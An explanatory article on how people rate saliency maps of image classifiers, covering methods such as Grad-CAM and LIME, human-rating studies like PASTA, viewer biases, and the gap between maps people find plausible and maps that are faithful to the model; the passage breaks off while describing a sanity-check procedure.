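# How people judge saliency maps of image models, and the biases that distort their judgement

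## What is a saliency map, and what are people asked to judge about it?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a picture that scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to a model's output. It is usually a coloured overlay, red where the score is high and blue or clear where it is low. Saliency maps are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, and researchers make them mainly for image classifiers. They hope that someone who sees which part of an X-ray or a street scene drove a prediction can tell a sound prediction from a mistaken one. Only experiments with people can show whether this works. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) found 68 experiments that measured how people perform with such maps.

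An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes one score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the scores fit a large collection of labelled photographs. Engineers don't write a description of a class, such as a gazelle, into the model, and they can't find one by reading the numbers afterwards.

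Most of the experiments with people used convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so early layers detect edges and later ones detect things like ears or wheels. The final layers turn the last feature maps into a score for each class.

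### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a given pixel changed by a tiny amount. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show that these maps tend to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered in no pattern a person can make out. They leave open whether the noise is an artefact or accurately reflects what the network uses.

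Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gives a much calmer picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout but already respond to parts of objects. Write $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ and $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, with cells $A^k_{ij}$. The method first computes how strongly the class score responds to each cell and averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map, which gives one weight per channel:

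$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative value with zero (the function called ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a photograph has water on the left and a dog on the right, and the last layer has two feature maps of four cells each. In this invented example, the fur map has the values 0 and 2 in its top row and 0 and 1 in its bottom row, and the water map has 3 and 0 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row. For the class "dog", the averaged gradients are 0.5 for fur and −0.2 for water, so the weighted sum is −0.6 and 1.0 in the top row and −0.2 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The last step sets the negative values to zero. The finished map therefore highlights the dog and leaves the water blank, even though the water lowered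 the dog score. A viewer cannot tell whether a blank region had no influence or counted against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that raise the score. They report that without the last step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question and located objects less well, so the look of the maps influenced the design. In VGG-16, a standard convolutional network of the time, the last layer yields a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. People see a soft blob that sits roughly over an object and shows no detail inside it.

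LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the class score. The viewer sees the few patches of the original photograph that most support the class, with the rest in grey.

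Integrated Gradients gradually brightens the picture from black and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) prove in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the pixel scores sum exactly to the difference between the picture's class score and the black image's. The resulting map still looks like scattered bright points.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradient maps. The averaged map has less speckle and shows a denser shape over the object. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

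*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network. Its maps look like engravings, with crisp edges, eyes and whiskers, but they are nearly the same whichever class is being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got almost identical maps for the two animals.

The same scores can also produce quite different pictures. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme pixels could turn a whole map almost black, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the scores by the photograph, which sharpens the picture, but the added sharpness may come from the photograph and reflect nothing about the network. People asked to compare two methods are therefore also comparing two sets of display choices.

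### "Grad-CAM" on vision transformers

Since late 2020 much of computer vision has moved to vision transformers. These models cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mix information between all tokens through self-attention. They have no convolutional feature maps, so a researcher who wants a Grad-CAM picture has to choose something to replace $A^k$.

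A model can produce many plausible saliency maps for the same image and class. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count six places within a single transformer block from which to take the values for a map. A model has many blocks, and there is more than one sensible way to compute the weights. Using a standard model, they got well over 100 plausible maps for one photograph of a terrier and one class. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the expected map.

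Few papers that apply Grad-CAM to transformers say which adaptation they used. In April 2026 Wall and colleagues searched two open collections of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*, and found 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and another 13 cited no method. Only 26 justified their adaptation or named the earlier work they followed, and those 26 used 13 different procedures. The search left out most medical journals, so the shares may differ there. An author with a hundred candidate maps can pick the most convincing one, knowingly or not, and two experiments that both report using "Grad-CAM" may have shown their participants very different maps.

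Even with a full description of the procedure, self-attention causes a further difficulty, because a token at the position of a dog's ear also carries evidence from the rest of the photograph. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, painted over single parts of images with a flat colour and found that existing part-based transformer classifiers still assigned those parts 75 to 95% of their earlier evidence. These classifiers do not use Grad-CAM, but any map that reads evidence off token positions could have the same error.

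### Faithful, plausible, useful

Three properties of a saliency map are easy to confuse, but one example can show how they differ. In a photograph of a husky on snow, a classifier labels the animal "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not define it.

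One map for this prediction might mark the snow, and another the muzzle and ears. The snow map has high faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model used. The muzzle map is unfaithful but has high plausibility, meaning that it matches what a person would expect or find convincing. Usefulness is how much a map improves a person's measured performance on a task, so it depends on the task. The snow map could help someone predict that the model will label a wolf on a lawn "husky", but it would not help a dog breeder who only has to name the animal.

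Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true map to compare with. A common substitute is to cover parts of the picture and record how far the class score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 photographs and found that Grad-CAM's ranking of regions agreed only loosely with the ranking from covering them (a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is full agreement). It is uncertain how much this counts against Grad-CAM, because the test itself may be flawed. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a picture with altered pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a flaw in the map from a flaw in the model, so they argued for their own method from mathematical axioms.

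Localisation metrics are a convenient automatic proxy for plausibility. They score how well a map overlaps the labelled object, but overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a butterfly on a leaf where the leaf also contributed to the prediction, so a correct map would highlight the leaf and score lower for it. Yet Smilkov and colleagues, who also had no true maps to compare against, counted it as a merit when a map highlighted only the object, a standard the snow map fails.

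### Three biases in the viewer

In 2022, Bertrand and colleagues collected 53 biases from work on explainable AI, though Müller points out that only two of the articles they covered dealt with saliency maps. Confirmation bias, automation bias and belief projection matter most for judgements of maps, and they are easily confused because they can all lead to the same wrong answer.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that support what one already believes. For example, someone glances at the husky and takes it for a wolf. When the classifier also answers "wolf", they read a blob over the muzzle as proof. If the classifier had answered "husky", the same person might have called the same blob vague.

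Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. The viewer defers to the machine, and need not have held any opinion beforehand. A person who would have said "husky" if left alone, or who never looked closely, accepts "wolf" because the software gave that label. This can happen without a saliency map, although a map may add to the impression that there was a reason for the label.

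Belief projection is a person's assumption that the model sees and decides as they would. People can assume this even if they distrust the model or have no view about the label. Suppose a viewer has to guess how a classifier will label a husky on grass. She recognizes huskies by their pale eyes and face markings, so she answers "husky, because of the face". The classifier does label it a husky, but because of the grass, so she will guess wrong when the picture shows a wolf on grass.

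Experimenters cannot tell which bias was at work if they record only that people accepted a wrong prediction. Recording each person's own answer before showing the model's helps. If people had already chosen the wrong label and the map made them more confident in it, confirmation bias is the more likely explanation. If they abandon a correct answer for the model's wrong one, that is automation bias. Belief projection is easiest to detect when people have to predict the model's answer, because their errors then tend to reflect how they would classify the image themselves.

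### What people are asked to do

Participants answer different questions in different studies, and results from one kind of task often can't be used to draw conclusions about another. Müller divides performance tasks into those that direct attention to the AI, such as predicting its output, and those that direct it to the image, such as finding the right label with the AI's help. She left ratings and preferences out of her review because what people say about an explanation can differ from how well they perform with it, and they can even perform worse with the method they prefer. The agreement and distinction tasks in the table take their names from HIVE, a protocol for testing visual explanations on people.

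| Task | What the person does | What it measures | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or rating | Rates, ranks or chooses between maps | Which maps people like, trust or find convincing | Faithfulness, or any gain in performance |
| Agreement | Sees one prediction with its map and says whether to believe it | How often people accept correct predictions, and how often wrong ones | Why they accept: faith in the model and their own reading of the photograph can give the same answer |
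| Distinction | Sees maps for several candidate classes and picks the correct class | Whether maps for right and wrong classes differ in a way people can use | Deference to the machine, since no single answer stands out as the model's |
| Forward simulation | Predicts what the model will output | Whether people can anticipate the model, mistakes included | Whether they would decide better themselves; if the model is accurate, naming the object is enough for a good score |
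| Joint human-AI classification | Gives the final label with the prediction and map at hand | Accuracy and speed of person and model together | Understanding of the model; the map's own effect, unless another group sees the prediction alone |
| Flaw detection | Judges whether a model relies on a spurious cue or has another defect | Whether maps expose the defect to someone who does not know of it | False alarms, unless some of the models are sound; behaviour in routine use |

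Wrong agreement means accepting an incorrect prediction. It can occur in an agreement task or in joint classification, but only if the experimenter includes incorrect predictions.

Many designs do not fit neatly into one row. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object each map depicted, which is close to a distinction task and has right answers. Workers named the right object in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. The more accurate network received +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

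The second result may not show that people can recognise a better model from its maps, because workers who simply preferred the tidier of two pictures would have given the same ratings as workers who understood what the pictures meant. The researchers also kept only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so no worker could accept a wrong prediction.

### How rarely anyone asks

Most papers on explanation methods report no study with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them used terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some kind of human study.

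That figure is probably too low, because the count would have missed papers that tested their method on volunteers but didn't mention it in the abstract. The search also covered explanations for text and tables as well as images. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. For methods that appear at the main venues, one in five is the safer estimate.

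Some studies with people also test very little. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many participants they had, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative.

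## Which maps do people prefer, and what in the picture wins them over?

Researchers commonly measure preferences in three ways. Some show people two or more maps of the same photograph side by side and ask them to pick the best one, and others ask them to rank the maps from best to worst. Others use a Likert scale, where people see one map at a time and rate how much they agree with a statement about it, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

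Whether people choose between maps or rate them affects how good a map appears to be. A side-by-side choice produces a winner even when every map is poor. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used both formats with the same 65 people. One kind of map won 58% of the choices, but its average rating for giving enough information was only 3.33, not far above the neutral 3. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 4 may mean the same as another person's 3.

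In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used an early mixture of choice and rating, but they asked people to compare two networks, not the maps themselves. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to compare popular explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. For images, the workers preferred explanation by example, which shows training pictures that resemble the one in question. The later studies described below left this option out, so their winning maps were never compared with it.

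### Twenty-four people and 633,000 ratings

The largest set of ratings comes from PASTA, a benchmark for comparing explanation methods by human judgement, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024). They took 250 test images from each of four collections: indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars; and monuments in four architectural styles. They ran 20 explanation methods on seven types of classifier, including ResNet50 (a convolutional network), ViT-B (a vision transformer) and several built on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps, and the other six produce a list of weighted concepts, such as "wheel" or "muzzle".

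Many of the methods ran on more than one classifier, which gave 46 combinations of method and classifier. For each of the 1,000 images, the researchers sampled about 21 of these combinations, and five people answered six questions about each explanation, for a total of 633,000 ratings.

All the ratings came from 24 annotators based in India, 17 women and 7 men, with an average age just under 25. They received training in deep learning and the explanation methods before they started, and the team met them every week to clear up confusion, so they were better informed than an ordinary user. The paper reports that each person rated 147 explanations, but the total is only possible if each rated about 4,400. The averages are very precise, but they reflect the preferences of 24 young adults in one country.

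Annotators answered on a five-point scale. In the first four questions, they judged whether the explanation matched their own, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any age or culture would understand it. In the last two, they judged how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image, first lightly and then strongly.

On every question but the last, saliency maps did better on average than concept lists. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that the exception has to do with the display, because a coloured overlay makes changes in the photograph underneath harder to notice. Which saliency method did best depended heavily on the classifier. These are the average scores on the first question for eight of the methods:

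| Method | How it builds the map | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | Adds up gradients from the input and from intermediate layers | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
| Deep Feature Factorization | Splits the feature maps into a few recurring components | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| ScoreCAM | Weights the feature maps by the output scores they produce | 3.32 | 3.19 | – |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the feature maps by averaged gradients | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
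| EigenCAM | Extracts the main pattern of variation in the feature maps | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| SHAP | Averages each region's effect on the score over many combinations of visible regions | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| AblationCAM | Removes parts and records how the output changes | 2.71 | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to the effect of greying out patches | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad on ResNet50 has the highest score of all 46 combinations, but its score on ViT-B is one of the lower ones. Grad-CAM also scores more than half a point lower on either transformer than on ResNet50. Many of these methods were developed around ResNet50, which may be why it did best overall. Wall and colleagues showed that there are many ways to adapt Grad-CAM to a transformer, so its 2.63 on ViT-B partly reflects the adaptation used and may not hold for others.

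The paper's summary names LIME and SHAP as favourites, which seems to conflict with the table, but the summary is based on a different count. The researchers listed each annotator's twelve best-rated techniques and counted how often each technique appeared. LIME and SHAP were near the top. A technique can appear on many of these lists without being first on any, so a reader could cite PASTA for at least two different answers to which method people prefer.

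EigenCAM shows the strongest pattern in the feature maps and does not use the class score, so for a photograph of a dog next to a car it draws the same map whichever class is being explained. Yet annotators rated it half a point above Grad-CAM on ViT-B and 0.87 points above it on CLIP. Viewers can evidently like a map that marks whatever stands out in the picture.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the ratings with computed properties of the maps. Stability had the strongest link. Maps that changed more when slight noise was added to the image tended to score lower on the first question, with a rank correlation of about −0.3. Annotators couldn't see this instability, since the first four questions each showed a single map. Perhaps methods that produce unstable maps also produce untidy ones. Sparser maps, which concentrate the score on few pixels, scored slightly lower (a correlation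 of −0.13). That link is weak, and EigenCAM's maps on ResNet50 were among the sparsest but still scored 3.12.

Measures of faithfulness were barely correlated with answers to the first question. The researchers altered pixels in the order in which each map ranked them and recorded how the model's confidence changed. Across four ways of altering the pixels, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people perform better with the maps they like.

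### What the first question measures

The first question reads, "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" This is very nearly the definition of plausibility. An annotator can answer it perfectly without knowing anything about the model, by thinking of the reasons she would give for "dog" and checking whether the map shows them. The annotators had no way to see what the model used, so their answers can't measure how faithful the map is to the model, although Kazmierczak and colleagues class the question under trustworthiness and describe the average scores as ratings of faithfulness.

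Annotators answered the second question, whether the explanation can be trusted, in almost the same way as the first. The average scores for the two questions never differ by more than 0.02 points in any combination for which the paper lists both. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they defined one star as total disagreement with the annotator's own reasoning and five stars as total agreement. People who read the scale that way would rate how much an explanation resembled their own for both questions.

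Annotators gave the maps an average of 3.46 for ease of understanding, but 2.83 for agreement with their own explanation. They often understood what a map highlighted but thought it was the wrong thing. For example, a map that marks a dog to explain the label "cat" would rate high for ease of understanding and low for agreement.

Fifteen of the annotators later ranked five qualities of an explanation by how much they valued them, putting trustworthiness first and "expectedness" fourth. They also ranked the six questions by importance and put the first question, about agreement with their own explanation, at the top. They did not think of themselves as rewarding what they expected, yet the question they considered most important was about that. Fifteen people are too few to make much of the exact order.

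The same fifteen people also wrote down which features led them to a class and drew boxes around the relevant parts of the image. Concept lists tended to score higher the more they overlapped with the annotator's own words, though the link was slight. For saliency maps, the total brightness inside the annotator's box was not related to the score, but the brightness of the whole map and the brightness outside the box both showed some relation to it. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that annotators pay a good deal of attention to the background. Whether a map matches people's expectations may therefore depend less on how strongly it marks the right place than on what else it marks.

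*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people read saliency maps in general by comparing them with their own explanations, and models this comparison mathematically.

### Predicting what people will like

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to imitate them. To score a saliency map, they overlay it on the photograph as a heatmap, as the annotators saw it, and the image encoder of a model such as CLIP or SigLIP turns the result into a list of numbers. A small neural network then converts these numbers and the predicted class into a score. They write a concept list as a sentence and score it the same way. The network learns to reproduce the most common of the five annotators' ratings. The researchers tested it on new images, explained by methods that were also left out of training.

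They measured success with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large misses much more heavily than near ones and compares the total with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one rating was $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Because the formula squares the distance between ratings, a four-star disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-star disagreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

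For the first question, the version with SigLIP reached 0.47, with a typical error of about one star. A single annotator, measured against the most common rating, reached 0.85. That comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the most common rating. For ease of understanding, the model reached only 0.24, against 0.73 for the annotators. The PASTA-score therefore predicts better than chance whether people will like a map, but it is a poor substitute for asking them, especially about ease of understanding.

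Leaving out the predicted class made almost no difference (0.469 against 0.471). This may be because the encoder can often identify the object from the photograph. Still, the result fits the idea that a good part of the ratings depends on what the picture looks like.

The PASTA-score agreed only partly with an existing model that imitates human saliency maps, although Kazmierczak and colleagues, who compared the two, report consistent rankings for three methods. Both put Guided Backpropagation last by a wide margin. But the older model placed RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, well ahead of Grad-CAM, while the PASTA-score put Grad-CAM slightly ahead.

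The researchers then used the score to produce maps that people should like. RISE tries out many random masks and favours those under which the class score stays high. They replaced its weighting with a mixture:

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{class}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary RISE, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the predicted human rating counts. Giving the rating some weight produced slightly tidier maps that located the object better. At $\lambda = 1$ the maps marked regions that had played no part in the model's output and left out some that had. They also tended to be large, but did not always fill the object's outline. The imitated annotators like maps that cover a large area, even if the maps don't match the object's shape closely.

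Larger models may make maps less attractive. In a comparison of four sizes of CLIP, predicted ratings for methods that read the model's activations fell as the model grew, most sharply between the two smallest. The example maps showed stray bright spots in the background, probably from tokens that large transformers use for storage. Ratings for methods that work only by covering parts of the image did not decline in this way. No people rated the maps in this comparison, so it shows at most how the annotators would have rated them.

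### Less noise

Bhusal and colleagues wanted to improve plain gradient maps, the speckled kind, by training the classifier differently. They start from the question of why such a map changes so much when the image hardly changes. For a model with a single layer, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $H$ is the function that turns their weighted sum into the output, they prove that

$$\|\phi(\mathbf{x}') - \phi(\mathbf{x})\| \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\|\mathbf{w}\|^2\,\|\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}\|$$

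The left side is the difference between the maps for an image $\mathbf{x}$ and a slightly altered copy $\mathbf{x}'$. It stays small if the weights are small and the output curve has no sharp bends. Real networks have many layers, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that smoother models should give steadier maps.

They tried two ways to achieve this. The first, adversarial training, looks for the tiny change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The second, used in addition to the first, blurs the feature maps after the first block of layers and adds the blurred version back in.

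The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They saw small images of clothes, everyday objects and animals, each with a gradient map from one of three networks, and did not know which network. They rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw all three networks' maps of an image side by side and chose the one that was easiest to understand.

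| Training of the network | Enough information (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurred feature maps | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People mostly explained their preferences by how the maps looked. They called the ordinary maps too noisy and complained of irrelevant pixels. They described the adversarial maps as sharp but missing parts of the object's structure. They praised their favourites for being clear and for matching the object better.

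Sparsity can't explain why people rated the third kind above the second, since the two were equally sparse. People seem to have rated the second kind lower because it left out the rest of the object. The third kind also had no clear advantage in faithfulness. When Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the model, the gradient maps of the three networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 on the clothes and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 on the other images. Those differences are small compared with a jump of more than a full point in the ratings.

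The maps also came from three different classifiers, and the computer vision students who took part gave more trust to the two that are less accurate on normal images. The ordinary network classified about 90% of the clothes and 91% of the other images correctly. The two adversarial networks classified about 80% of each correctly, so they made roughly twice as many mistakes, though they hold up far better against deliberately altered images. The students were told none of this and based their greater trust on the adversarial networks' cleaner maps.

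### Whole shapes

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, changed the units from which the map is made. SHAP and LIME usually divide a photograph into patches, and the borders of these patches may cut through an object or merge it with its surroundings. MorphoSHAP instead takes connected regions that are brighter or darker than what lies around them, such as a clock face or a street sign. It hides these shapes in many combinations and gives each one its average effect on the class score, $\hat\phi_i$. The value at a pixel $p$ of the finished map is

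$$H(p) = \sum_i \hat\phi_i\, m_i(p)$$

where $m_i(p)$ is 1 inside shape $i$ and 0 outside. Every pixel of a shape gets the same amount, so the map consists of flat areas whose borders follow the edges in the photograph. A Grad-CAM blob has no such borders.

In the study with people, each participant worked through 20 photographs. For each one, they first guessed the object from only the part that one map highlighted, with the rest hidden. Then they saw the full photograph with its correct label and four maps, one each from Grad-CAM and three region-based methods, MorphoSHAP, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. MorphoSHAP got 60.1% of the preferences, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%.

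These shares call for some caution. People saw four maps and could choose up to two, but the paper reports shares for only three, which add up to 100%, and leaves out PartitionSHAP's. It also gives the number of participants as both 43 and 42, and reports 976 trials, although 43 people viewing 20 photographs each would make 860. Any correction would probably leave such a large lead in place, but it may change the exact figures.

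The instructions matter more than the arithmetic. Participants were told to choose maps that helped them understand the class, and whose highlighted regions accurately picked out the relevant pixels without being too broad to be informative. A participant who follows these rules will favour a compact region with a precise outline, which MorphoSHAP is designed to draw. Votes for MorphoSHAP therefore show that people can recognise such a map, but much less about which map they would have chosen without these instructions.

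The guessing task suggests that the preference depended little on what the maps revealed. People named the object in 89.7% of cases with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, although they preferred MorphoSHAP about four times as often. The researchers gave all methods the same visible area, so Grad-CAM's higher score did not come from showing more of the photograph.

### How the question favours the object

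The studies' questions favour maps that cover the object, each for a slightly different reason, even though none of the studies asked people directly whether a map does so.

| Study | What people judged | Why a map of the object does well |
|---|---|---|
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Whether the map agrees with their own explanation of the class | Most people would explain "dog" by pointing at the dog |
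| Bhusal and colleagues | Whether the map is informative, inspires trust and is comprehensible | A recognisable shape is easier to understand than scattered pixels |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Which map is clearest and picks out the relevant pixels | People saw the correct label, so they took the object's pixels to be the relevant ones |

Participants in the MorphoSHAP study were told what the photograph showed, but the study description does not mention that they were told the model's answer. If the model had mistaken the titi monkey in one of the pictures for a squirrel, a good explanation of that mistake might have marked the tail or the branch, but a participant who knew only that the picture showed a monkey would look for a map that marked the monkey.

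A faithful map of the classifier that called a husky a wolf because of the snow would get low ratings on all three sets of questions. It marks the snow, so it disagrees with how anyone would explain "wolf", makes the classification look untrustworthy, and highlights pixels that have nothing to do with the animal. The trust question is the most defensible of the three here, since a viewer who sees the map is right to distrust the classification. But if researchers count a low trust rating against the map, they will rank a method that reveals a model's flaw below one that hides it.

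Researchers who want to show that their new method is better also choose the wording, the rival methods and the images. This needn't involve bad intent, since someone who believes good maps isolate objects will naturally write instructions that say so.

### The same scores, drawn differently

A saliency method computes a grid of numbers, which can be shown in different ways. A heatmap turns every number into a colour. A contour drawing outlines the region where the numbers are above some value. A binary mask shows that region and hides the rest.

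With the last two, the choice of threshold can change what the map appears to show. Suppose a map gives a dog's muzzle a score of 0.9, the rest of the dog 0.6 and the snow around it 0.3. With the threshold at 0.8 the mask shows a muzzle, at 0.5 it shows a dog, and at 0.2 it shows a dog in the snow. A viewer would draw different conclusions about what the model used, even though the model and the scores are the same. A heatmap needs no threshold, but its colour scale is also a hidden choice. Software usually stretches the colours so that the highest score in each map is red, which can make a region that barely affected the prediction look as decisive as one that settled it.

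In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed people maps drawn as heatmaps, contours or binary masks and asked whether each map aligned with an object in the image. Their answers depended on how the map was drawn as well as on the map itself. People were more forgiving of maps that covered more than the object than of maps that covered too little of it, and they more readily approved maps whose values were nearly all either high or low.

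Localisation metrics are stricter than the people in this study about maps that include background. A common metric divides the area shared by the map and the object by the total area they cover together. If the object fills 100 cells, a map that marks only 50 of them scores 50/100, or 0.5. A map that marks all 100 plus another 100 cells of background scores 100/200, which is also 0.5, but the people in this study would have been more likely to accept it. Developers can therefore often win approval by lowering the threshold so that the map marks more of the image.

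The same preference seems to appear in the other studies. Bhusal and colleagues' participants objected that the adversarial maps left out parts of the object, and maps tuned to the PASTA-score grew large. MorphoSHAP's flat areas look more like a binary mask than Grad-CAM's gradual fade does, and this may have won it votes regardless of which regions it marked. The effects of appearance and of the regions marked can't be separated in the MorphoSHAP study, because the methods differed in both. Separating them would require drawing Grad-CAM's scores with hard edges, or MorphoSHAP's with soft ones, and asking people again.

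Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tried to replace the object's outline with a better target. They asked many people to mark the parts of an image that matter for its class, then combined the answers into a graded mask that gives more weight to regions more people marked. A dog's face would then count for more than its back, whereas an outline treats them equally. They used the masks to evaluate Grad-CAM and LIME without setting a threshold, and found the masks more effective than outlines. When they compared the results with people's direct ratings of the same kind of maps, they found biases in the ratings. The graded mask is a more careful measure of plausibility than a single rating, but it still measures only what people consider important.

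When a photograph is blurred, the classifier's saliency map tends to drift away from the object. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) trained a model called Debiased-CAM to produce, from the blurred picture, the map that the sharp one would have given. The "bias" in the name refers to the distortion of the image, not to bias in the viewer. In their user studies, people found these maps more truthful and more helpful than the distorted ones, and did better at their task with them.

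The researchers call the corrected maps faithful, meaning faithful to the map of the sharp image. But when an ordinary classifier labels a blurred photograph, the displaced map might be the accurate one, since the network may have used the wrong region. Debiased-CAM trains the prediction and the map together, so its predictions improve as well. If a developer corrected only the map, viewers would see a sensible explanation for a prediction the model had reached some other way.

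## Are the maps people prefer also faithful or useful?

Suppose a classifier recognises huskies mainly by the snow around them. It gives a photo of a husky on snow a score of 0.90 for "husky". One saliency map of this prediction marks the snow, and another marks the dog.

To compute a deletion score, software blacks out the photograph's regions one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and records the class score after each step. The deletion score is the average of these class scores. If the map ranks the regions correctly, the class score falls early and the average is low. In this invented example, the photograph has two regions of snow and two of dog. Blacking out a snow region lowers the class score by 0.35, and blacking out a dog region lowers it by 0.05.

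| Map | Start | 1 region gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the snow | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Marks the dog | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The snow map is the more faithful one, but raters who go by their own explanation of "husky" will choose the dog map.

### Maps of an untrained network

With a real classifier, nobody knows beforehand whether it relies on the snow. Researchers can still test a map method, because a map that explains what a network has learned should change when they destroy the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea:

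1. Compute the map of a photograph, such as one of a small bird called a junco, with a trained network. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.
2. Replace the learned weights in the network's top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Work down through the network block by block, until after 17 rounds no learned weights remain.
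4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with measures such as the rank correlation between the pixels' scores.

They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the rest intact, with similar results.

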